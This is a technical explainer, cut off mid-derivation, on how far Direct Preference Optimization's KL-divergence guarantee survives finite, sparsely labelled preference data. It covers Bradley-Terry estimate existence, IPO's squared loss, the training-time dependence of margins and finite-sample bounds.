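# How much of DPO's KL guarantee survives finite preference data and unseen completions

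## What the KL guarantee says and what it assumes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a separate reward model to the judgements, then let the language model generate answers and reinforce the ones that score well, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). DPO trains the language model directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model or generating answers during training. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the models trained with some form of DPO in 2025, though he thinks most labs can now get higher peak performance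 by other means.

The RLHF objective penalises a model for moving away from the starting model. DPO inherits this penalty through its derivation. Under ideal conditions, the model that minimises the DPO loss also best trades reward against the penalty, so there is a limit on how far it moves from the starting model. But the derivation concerns the best of all possible models, under a reward that has a value for every possible answer, whereas a training run fits a neural network to a finite set of labelled pairs.

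### Policies, pairs and two directions of KL

A policy $\pi$ is a language model seen as a probability distribution over completions $y$ for each prompt $x$. DPO measures deviation from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a model already fine-tuned on good example answers. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two completions, one labelled chosen ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). In the standard recipe, developers sample both completions from the reference policy and ask a person which is better.

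To turn such labels into numbers, DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every completion has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one completion is the logistic function of a difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two completions have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 raises the chance for the higher-reward completion to 73%, and a difference of 2 raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every completion of a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

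Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and its value depends on which of them supplies the samples. The reverse KL averages over completions from the trained policy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages the opposite ratio over completions from the reference policy. Plain "KL" means the reverse direction from here on.

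Either the reverse or the forward KL can be infinite while the other is small. For example, if a reference policy splits its probability evenly between two completions, and training moves a tenth of the probability to a third completion that the reference policy never produces, the reverse KL is infinite while the forward KL is only about 0.11. If training instead moves everything onto one of the original two, the reverse KL is 0.69 and the forward KL is infinite. Measuring or optimising the reverse KL also requires fresh samples from the model in training, whereas samples from the reference policy are enough for the forward KL. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) centres its analysis on this practical difference.

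### The best policy and how far it can move

For a single prompt, the objective behind both RLHF and DPO is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\beta > 0$ sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. Training averages this over prompts, but a policy with no restrictions can treat each prompt separately, so solving it for one prompt is enough. Putting both terms under one expectation gives

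$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. Its values add up to $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ instead of 1. Dividing by $Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$, repairs that and produces the policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

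and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

KL is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximiser. The formula for $\pi^*$ is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through control theory in the 2000s and identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics.

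The limit on KL takes one more line. The reference policy is itself a candidate, and its KL from itself is zero, so $J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is simply its mean reward. The ideal optimum does at least as well, and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{\beta}.$$

The policy must gain at least $\beta$ of reward for each nat it moves from the reference policy. If all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the right-hand side is at most $2R/\beta$, and Song and colleagues prove the same bound for any policy that exactly optimises the objective against a bounded reward model. Substituting $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ into the last formula for $J$ shows that the ideal optimum has a higher $J$ than the reference policy by $\beta$ times the forward KL. The slack in the inequality is therefore exactly the forward KL,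 and the two directions of KL add up to the reward gain divided by $\beta$.

The log-ratio of each individual completion is also bounded. This is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. At the ideal optimum it equals $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is an average of $e^{r/\beta}$, its logarithm lies between the smallest and largest values of $r/\beta$, so every log-ratio lies between $-2R/\beta$ and $2R/\beta$. This bound holds for all completions, including those that appear in no preference pair.

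An example with three completions shows the sizes involved. Let $\beta = 1$.

| Completion | Reference probability | Reward | Probability at the ideal optimum | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.697 | 0.555 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.256 | −0.445 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.047 | −1.445 |

Here $Z = 0.4e + 0.4 + 0.2e^{-1} \approx 1.561$, and a completion gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z \approx 0.445$, so B loses some. The mean reward rises from 0.2 to about 0.649. The KL is about 0.20 nats and the forward KL about 0.25, which add up to the reward gain of 0.449. The general bound $2R/\beta$ allows 2 nats. Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 moves the optimum to about (0.874, 0.118, 0.008) and raises the KL to 0.51. As $\beta$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to A and the KL approaches $\log(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, which is low only because A was likely to begin with.

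The general limit is loose at common settings. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default. With rewards between −1 and 1, the KL divergence can then reach up to 20 nats, and a single completion can become up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times more likely than under the reference model. Even the ideal guarantee therefore bounds the divergence but still allows the model to behave quite differently from its reference.

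### From the optimum to the DPO loss

So far the reward was known. In practice only the labels are, and the central step in DPO is to read the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. The second term is a sum over all possible completions and impractical to compute. But it is the same for every completion of a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two of them, so it cancels:

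$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right).$$

Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the labels in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, m_\theta)\big], \qquad m_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

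The quantity $m_\theta$ is the margin, the log-ratio of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one.

In the ideal case, minimising this loss recovers $\pi^*$. Suppose the pairs A–B and B–C in the example each have so many labels that the observed frequencies equal the Bradley-Terry probabilities. People then prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, and B to C just as often. The loss on each comparison is lowest when the predicted frequency matches the observed one, so A's log-ratio must exceed B's by 1, and B's must exceed C's by 1. The three log-ratios are then $c+1$, $c$ and $c-1$ for some constant $c$. The policy's three probabilities must add up to 1, so $c$ must be $-\log Z \approx -0.445$, which gives the log-ratios in the last column of the table. The trained policy therefore matches $\pi^*$ on every completion and satisfies the same limit on KL.

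### What Theorem 1 proves

Rafailov and colleagues support the change of variables with a theorem. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same ideal optimum, so each class of them can be treated as one reward. Theorem 1 states that if $\beta > 0$ and the reference policy gives every completion a positive probability, each class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. To prove this, they subtract $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$, which leaves the implicit reward of the ideal optimum for $r$. A proposition in the appendix shows that each class contains only one such reward.

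This theorem shows that, whatever reward produced the labels, some policy can implicitly represent an equivalent one, so DPO gives up no generality by dropping the reward model. Neither the theorem nor its proof involves a dataset, so it leaves open whether training on a finite set of pairs recovers the reward class that generated the labels or a different class that fits those pairs equally well. On that question, Rafailov and colleagues remark only that DPO is consistent under suitable assumptions about the distribution of the preference data, because it fits a reparameterized Bradley-Terry model.

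Song and colleagues object that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the implicit reward matches the true reward at every prompt and every completion. Supervised learning can at best guarantee a small average error on data like its training data. Their objection seems right, because the limit on KL above used the reward of every completion, through $Z(x)$. A small average error still allows a large error on a completion that the data distribution rarely produces.

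### What has to hold

The guarantee holds for a trained DPO model if all of the following assumptions are true. Every completion has a finite reward and a positive probability under the reference model. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The preference pairs cover every completion, and the number of labels is unlimited. The policy class is unrestricted, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the loss.

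Whether rewards are finite depends on the labellers as well as the completions. If every labeller always prefers one completion to another, no finite reward difference fits their preferences. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) obtains a finite reward by assuming that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. With finitely many prompts and completions, the rewards then share a common bound, but it can be large. For example, 99% agreement corresponds to a reward difference of about 4.6, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal log-ratios of the two completions differ by about 46 nats.

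A language model with an ordinary softmax output gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so the condition on the reference policy holds in theory. But Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, warn that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated wherever that probability is very small. They also note that real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and annotators differ in ways that a single reward function cannot express.

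Even with the right preference model, the $\beta$ in the DPO loss may differ from the KL coefficient. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) adds a noise scale $s$ for the annotators, so that preference probabilities are $\sigma(\Delta r/s)$ for a reward difference $\Delta r$. The $\beta$ in the loss then equals the KL coefficient divided by $s$. A developer who sets $\beta = 0.1$ when the noise scale is 2 is solving the original problem with a KL coefficient of 0.2, which is the value to use in the limit if reward is measured in its original units.

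The requirement on the pairs is the hardest to meet in practice. Not every pair has to be compared, but the comparisons must link all possible completions into a chain, as A–B and B–C do in the example. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the 53-token limit that Song and colleagues set for summaries allows around $10^{249}$ completions per prompt. In their experiment on movie reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and formed six pairs from each four. Those pairs don't determine the probability of any completion outside the four. The labels are also limited. With one label per pair, the observed frequency is always 0 or 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

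Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum by assuming a "general non-parametric policy class", which allows any assignment of probabilities. A neural network can represent far fewer assignments. This restriction does limited harm to the guarantee for the original objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that maximising $J$ over a restricted class amounts to finding the member with the smallest KL to $\pi^*$. The limit on KL also still holds, because its proof only compares the best policy in the class with the reference policy, which belongs to the class.

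*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can lose this protection when the policy class is restricted. DPO then picks the policy in that class whose implied preference probabilities best match the true ones, weighted by how often each comparison occurs in the data. In the paper's example, three completions have rewards 2, 3 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and the trained policy has a single parameter $\theta$ that makes the probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. If nearly all pairs compare the first completion with the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit that comparison, which lowers the probability of the second completion, the best one. The paper analyses large $\beta$, but the example is also easy to work out at $\beta = 1$. With the other comparisons vanishingly rare, $\theta$ settles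 near 1, the mean reward drops from 2 to about 1.85, and the KL rises to about 0.27. Even with unlimited clean labels and exact minimisation, the policy has lost reward by moving away from the reference, which the inequality for the ideal optimum forbids.

Exact minimisation is a strong assumption. The definition of the DPO estimator in *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) assumes that the log-ratios are finite and that some policy attains the minimum. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not constrain the intermediate policies during training. Developers typically keep one of these intermediate policies. Song and colleagues, for instance, train their DPO summarisers for a single pass through the data.

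If one of these conditions fails, nothing else in the loss limits the KL. The code in Rafailov and colleagues' paper takes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions under the trained and reference models, forms the margin, multiplies it by $\beta$ and applies the log-sigmoid. It contains no KL term and draws no samples from the trained policy, although the reverse KL is defined as an average over such samples. Lambert recommends computing the reference log-probabilities once and storing them, which works because the completions never change during training. In RLHF with PPO, the current policy generates new completions throughout training, and a penalty on each one's log-ratio is subtracted from the reward, so a completion that has become far too likely is soon sampled and penalized. In DPO, $\beta$ only scales the margin between two completions fixed before training.

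## What the loss constrains when each pair has few labels

How far DPO moves the two completions in a pair depends on how many labels that pair has. Suppose people prefer completion A to completion B 80% of the time, and the data contain unlimited labels for this one comparison. The expected loss at a margin $m$ of A over B is

$$-0.8\log\sigma(\beta m) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\beta m).$$

Increasing the margin lowers the loss on the labels for A and raises it on the labels for B. The total loss is smallest where $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8$, so the best margin is $\log(4)/\beta$, about 13.9 nats at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.8 nats at $\beta = 0.5$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A against B are then about a million times their value under the reference policy, and at $\beta = 0.5$ they are 16 times that value. In this case $\beta$ works as intended, since a fivefold increase in $\beta$ makes the margin five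 times smaller.

Suppose the pair has a single label that favours A. The observed frequency is 1, and the loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{-\beta m})$, which falls as the margin rises and approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss reaches 0.1 at a margin of 22.5 nats, 0.01 at 46 nats and 0.001 at 69 nats. At $\beta = 0.5$, the margins for the same losses are 4.5, 9.2 and 13.8 nats. A higher $\beta$ lowers the margin at which the loss becomes small, but the loss has no minimum at any $\beta$.

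Adding labels to each pair reduces the problem of unanimous labels only slowly. If the true preference probability is $p$, then $k$ independent labels all agree with probability $p^k + (1-p)^k$. The same expression appears in a proof in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026). With $p = 0.8$, five labels all agree about 33% of the time, and ten labels about 11% of the time. Clearer preferences need more labels. Getting the chance of unanimity below 5% takes 14 labels at $p = 0.8$ and 59 at $p = 0.95$.

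### When a finite estimate exists

Statisticians met this problem in sport and taste tests long before anyone applied the Bradley-Terry model to language models. In *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, Butler and Whelan (2000) describe it in terms of teams and games. They credit Ford (1957) with the exact condition, which is that the best-fitting strengths are finite if and only if the teams cannot be split into two groups where one group won every game against the other.

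The same condition can be stated using a graph with a point for each completion and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each labelled comparison. The graph is strongly connected if a path along the arrows leads from every completion to every other one. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives strong connectivity as the necessary and sufficient condition for a unique finite estimate, once a convention fixes the constant that can be added to all rewards. Butler and Whelan also derive what happens to each pair when the condition fails. If paths run both ways between two completions, the fitted preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only from A to B, the fitted probability that A beats B is 1, which for DPO means an infinite margin. If no path runs either way, the data do not constrain the probability.

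A finite estimate therefore requires more than the chain of comparisons needed in the ideal case, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes. Some labels must also conflict with others.

A single pair with one label gives a graph with one arrow and no return path. If each prompt is fitted separately, a dataset with one such pair per prompt never meets the condition, however many prompts it contains. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some public preference datasets have this format. They prove that if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, DPO's minimiser moves from the reference policy at very large $\beta$ to the single best completion as $\beta$ approaches zero. With one label per prompt, the observed probabilities are all 0 or 1, so the assumption fails and even a very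 large $\beta$ does not bring the minimiser back to the reference policy.

More pairs per prompt don't help much if each has only one label. In the earlier example, completions A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and −1. If each of the three possible pairs gets one label, the graph is strongly connected only when the labels form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which happens about 13% of the time. The estimate is then finite but wrong, because a cycle of single labels fits best when all three rewards are equal. In the other 87% of cases, the labels are consistent with a ranking, and the loss pushes every margin to infinity. The margins also diverge for the six pairs that Rafailov and colleagues formed from four completions in their movie review experiment, whenever the labels are consistent with a ranking.

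A simple sufficient condition is that the two completions in every compared pair each beat the other at least once, and that the comparisons link all the completions. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* gives a bound on how many labels are enough to meet this condition with high probability. If the strongest preference among four completions is 80%, 25 labels on each of the six pairs, or 150 for one prompt, keep the risk that any pair's labels are unanimous below 5%.

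A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so disagreement among annotators on similar prompts can partly replace repeated labels on one prompt. This only works if the model can't fit every label at once. If some change to the parameters can keep raising the margin of every pair, the loss again has no minimum. Butler and Whelan call this complete separation, the standard term in logistic regression.

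### The argument from deterministic preferences

The best-known account of what this does to the KL penalty comes from Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They start from a family of objectives,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

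where $\mu$ is the distribution that produced the completions in the data, $\tau$ has the role of $\beta$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, choosing the log-odds $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO.

The log-odds heavily weight preferences that are already near-unanimous. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the log-odds are infinite and outweigh any finite penalty, so the optimal policy gives the losing completion zero probability whatever the value of $\tau$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the penalty weakens steadily as preferences become more deterministic, and that small samples worsen the problem because a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100% in a few labels.

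They also explain why RLHF may be less affected in practice. Developers usually regularise the reward model or stop its training before it fits such labels exactly, so its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model and lacks this protection. The argument concerns training practice more than the two objectives. An appendix to the same paper proves that DPO and RLHF share an optimum whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, even for preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model that fitted single labels exactly would have infinite rewards too. But once a developer stops training the reward model, its rewards have some finite bound $R$, and the policy that best trades reward against the KL penalty has a KL of at most $2R/\beta$. Stopping DPO early also leaves a finite margin, but no KL penalty then acts on it.

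The paper tests the prediction by training a policy over three completions with one label per pair: $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $a$ over $c$. After 18,000 optimisation steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on $a$ at every $\tau$ tried, across ten random seeds. The experiment is very small, but it matches the graph condition exactly because no arrow leads back to $a$.

### A squared loss with a finite target

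Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose replacing the log-odds with the preference probability, $\Psi(q) = q$, and call the method identity preference optimization (IPO). The reward of a completion is then its chance of beating a random completion from the data distribution, which cannot exceed 1. If the reference policy produced the data, that policy's mean reward is 1/2. The inequality from the ideal case then limits the KL of the optimum to $1/(2\tau)$, or 5 nats at $\tau = 0.1$, even if every preference is unanimous.

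In terms of labelled pairs, the objective becomes a squared loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(m_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

For a pair with one label, the loss is smallest at a margin of $1/(2\tau)$ and rises beyond it. When labels conflict, the margin that minimizes the loss is $(2\hat p - 1)/(2\tau)$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share of labels for the favoured completion. The table below compares the two losses for a pair with five labels and a true preference probability of 80%, with $\beta = \tau = 0.1$.

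| Labels for the favoured completion | Chance | Best DPO margin (nats) | Best IPO margin (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 33% | infinite | 5 |
| 4 of 5 | 41% | 13.9 | 3 |
| 3 of 5 | 20% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 2 of 5 | 5% | −4.1 | −1 |

With unlimited labels, the optimal margin would be 13.9 nats for DPO and 3 nats for IPO. A unanimous sample therefore makes IPO overshoot by 2 nats, while DPO has no finite optimum. In the experiment with three completions, a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 1$, IPO's loss is minimized when $a$, $b$ and $c$ have probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23%, whereas DPO pushes these probabilities toward 100%, 0% and 0%.

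Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, observe that multiplying the probabilities of both completions in a pair by the same number leaves the margin unchanged. Even IPO's finite target, like DPO's loss, therefore controls only the ratio of the two probabilities and neither probability on its own. If the reference policy gives each completion 10% and the IPO target is 1 nat, a policy that gives them 14.6% and 5.4% has zero loss. So does a policy that gives them 0.146% and 0.054% and puts the remaining 99.8% on completions outside the pair.

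Jiang and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty fails in IPO as well, because real data almost never contain enough pairs to determine the policy. This is consistent with the theory behind IPO, since Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique only if the data distribution gives positive probability to the same completions as the reference policy. Their appendix gives an example with three completions, one missing from the data, in which infinitely many policies minimise the loss. IPO prevents the unbounded margin that results from too few labels, but it does not determine how the policy distributes the rest of the probability.

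### How the loss behaves near the reference policy

Training starts at the reference policy, where every margin is zero, so the shape of the loss around that point matters as much as its distant minimum. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write DPO, IPO and several other losses as $\mathbb{E}[f(\beta m)]$ for a convex function $f$ and expand this around $m = 0$. For DPO the expansion is

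$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta m)\big] \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[m] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[m^2].$$

The linear term falls as chosen completions become more likely relative to rejected ones. The quadratic term pulls the policy towards the reference policy, because it is smallest when every margin in the data is zero. Both terms are averages over the pairs in the data, so each completion is weighted by how often the data distribution produced it.

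If the expansion held everywhere, DPO would have a finite target margin much like IPO's, at $2/\beta$ for a pair with one label, but the expansion breaks down well before that point. At $\beta m = 1$ it gives 0.318, close to the true loss of 0.313. At $\beta m = 2$, where the expansion has its minimum, it gives 0.193 against a true loss of 0.127, and at $\beta m = 4$ it gives 0.693 against 0.018. The slope of the true loss is always negative, so for a pair with one label the quadratic term only slows the growth of the margin. Tang and colleagues distinguish losses of this kind from the squared loss and the hinge loss, under which the margin stops growing or shrinks back once it is large enough.

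Under some conditions the quadratic term does act as a KL penalty. Suppose the completions in each pair are independent samples from the reference policy, the dataset is large, and the policy has moved only slightly. The KL is then approximately a quarter of $\mathbb{E}[m^2]$. Putting this into the expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx \log 2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}[m]\Big),$$

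so $\beta$ is again the price of a nat of KL, now set against the average margin instead of the reward. Further from the reference policy, the match requires on-policy data. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the squared margin is proportional to the gradient of the KL if both completions come from the current policy, with the samples held fixed while taking the gradient. DPO keeps using the old pairs, so the two gradients drift apart as the policy moves.

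The gap can be large. Suppose the reference policy gives three completions probabilities of 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, and training raises the rare one to 50% and lowers the others to 25% each. The KL is then 1.61 nats, but a quarter of the mean squared margin over pairs from the reference policy is only 0.10, because those pairs seldom include the completion whose probability changed most.

Tang and colleagues also construct a case in which reducing the squared term can fail to reduce the KL. Their reference policy is a mixture of three bell curves on a line, the trained policy is the same mixture shifted sideways, and the data come from three narrower bell curves. Both quantities are zero when the shift is zero, but the squared term has other local minima at large shifts, where gradient descent could get stuck. Since DPO starts from a shift of zero, this mainly matters for policies that have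 already moved far from the reference.

Their measurements on a summarisation task are consistent with this. The KL and the squared term rose together when $\beta$ was large and margins stayed small, but the relationship was much looser when $\beta$ was small. Where the two rose together, half the mean squared margin ranged from roughly 0.03 to 3 and the KL from roughly 0.3 to 30. The paper describes the KL as varying far more drastically, which is true in absolute terms, although both quantities grew by a factor of about 100. Small changes in the squared term, which the loss restrains, can therefore accompany changes in the KL about ten times as large.

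### Why training time matters as well as β

When the loss has no minimum, the final margin depends on when training stops. The simplest case is plain gradient descent on one pair with one label. Assume that the sensitivity of the margin to the parameters stays constant, and let $T$ be the learning rate times the number of steps times the squared length of the margin's gradient. For small steps, the margin then satisfies

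$$\beta m + e^{\beta m} = 1 + \beta^2 T.$$

| $T$ | Margin at $\beta = 0.1$ (nats) | Margin at $\beta = 0.5$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 45.7 | 15.6 |
| 100,000 | 69.0 | 20.3 |

Late in training, each tenfold increase in $T$ adds about $2.3/\beta$ nats to the margin. This growth is slow, but the margin still passes the 13.9 nats that unlimited labels would give at $\beta = 0.1$ and keeps rising. Early in training, a higher $\beta$ produces a larger margin because $\beta$ also multiplies the gradient. A higher $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference only after some time.

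Developers normally use optimisers such as Adam, which divide the gradient by a running estimate of its size. $\beta$ therefore has little effect on the size of the first steps, and a shrinking gradient slows the margin's growth less than the table suggests. The learning rate and the number of steps still matter. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard way to curb this kind of overfitting.

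Tang and colleagues studied the combined effect on summarisation. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth, relabelled the data with it, and trained smaller policies for 20,000 steps at different values of $\beta$, saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. For DPO, the checkpoints from neighbouring values of $\beta$ formed a nearly continuous curve of KL against quality, so a developer can probably reach a given KL with several values of $\beta$ by choosing when to stop training. But a $\beta$ of 0.01 easily led to a large KL and worse summaries, and a $\beta$ of 100 kept the policy so close to the reference that it struggled to reach the best quality.

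The squared loss gave a smaller KL than DPO's logistic loss when $\beta$ was large, but the losses behaved similarly when $\beta$ was small. This suggests that IPO's finite target helps less in practice than one would expect from the contrast between 5 nats and infinity, since a training run of ordinary length may stop before reaching either. It is hard to estimate a trained model's KL from $\beta$ without also knowing the learning rate and the number of steps.

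### What finite-sample theory guarantees

Learning theory can still give guarantees with one label per pair if the aim is to predict preferences across many prompts rather than recover the reward for each one. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a measure they call contextual preference accuracy. A policy gets full credit on a comparison if the margin has the right sign, meaning that the ratio of the preferred completion's probability to the other's is higher than under the reference policy. It gets half credit if the ratio is unchanged.

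If the expected DPO loss exceeds its lowest achievable value by $\varepsilon$, this accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the best possible. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore allows a shortfall of up to 14 percentage points, and an excess of 0.001 allows up to 4.5 points.

Part of the excess may be impossible to remove, because preferences need not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must therefore prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, the ranking is still consistent, but the three log-odds add up to 1. Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average square of this sum over random triples of completions. They prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and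 that it can increase the excess loss by as much as a twenty-fourth of its value, however large the network is. Gopalan and colleagues identified a separate problem, in which preferences do follow the Bradley-Terry model but the policy class is too narrow to represent them.

The theorem for finite data combines these sources of error. It applies to networks whose scores, which correspond to DPO's implicit rewards, are clipped to lie between $-B$ and $B$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the excess loss after training on $n$ independent pairs is at most the sum of four terms:

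- an approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows
- the triangle-curl divided by 24
- a complexity term, which measures how well the network can fit random labels and tends to grow with its size
- a sampling term, $2\log(1+e^{2B})\sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$

The sampling term alone makes the guarantee weak at realistic dataset sizes. With $B = 1$, 60,000 pairs and 95% confidence, it is about 0.024, which allows an accuracy shortfall of up to 22 points even if the other three terms are zero. Lowering that limit to 5 points would take about 21 million pairs. These are worst-case bounds, and actual performance may be much better. In the example where people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 73% of the time each, a single set of rewards gets every comparison right, although the bound allows for errors.

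Clipping keeps the margins finite in this theorem. It holds scores between $-B$ and $B$, which limits the margin to $2B/\beta$, or 20 nats at $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, even if every label for a pair agrees. It would also restore the limit of $2B/\beta$ on the KL, since the theorem's policy is the exact optimum for a bounded reward. But computing that policy requires $Z(x)$, an impractical sum over all possible completions. An ordinary DPO run trains the language model's own probabilities without clipping or that sum, so neither limit applies.

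Like the DPO loss, the accuracy measure depends only on ratios. Wills and colleagues state that both completions in a pair may lose probability while their ratio changes in the right direction, and that high accuracy does not show that the model generates better answers. A policy could have perfect accuracy on the data and still generate mostly completions that do not appear in it.

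## Why the loss leaves unseen completions undetermined

Unlimited labels solve the problem of unanimous votes, but only for completions that someone compared. Take the earlier example, in which A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose annotators compare A with B an unlimited number of times and never compare C with anything. They prefer A 73.1% of the time, so the DPO loss is lowest when A's log-ratio exceeds B's by exactly 1. The reference policy gives A and B equal probability, so A must become $e$ times as likely as B. Every policy of the form

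$$\pi_c = \big((1-c)\,0.731,\;\; (1-c)\,0.269,\;\; c\big)$$

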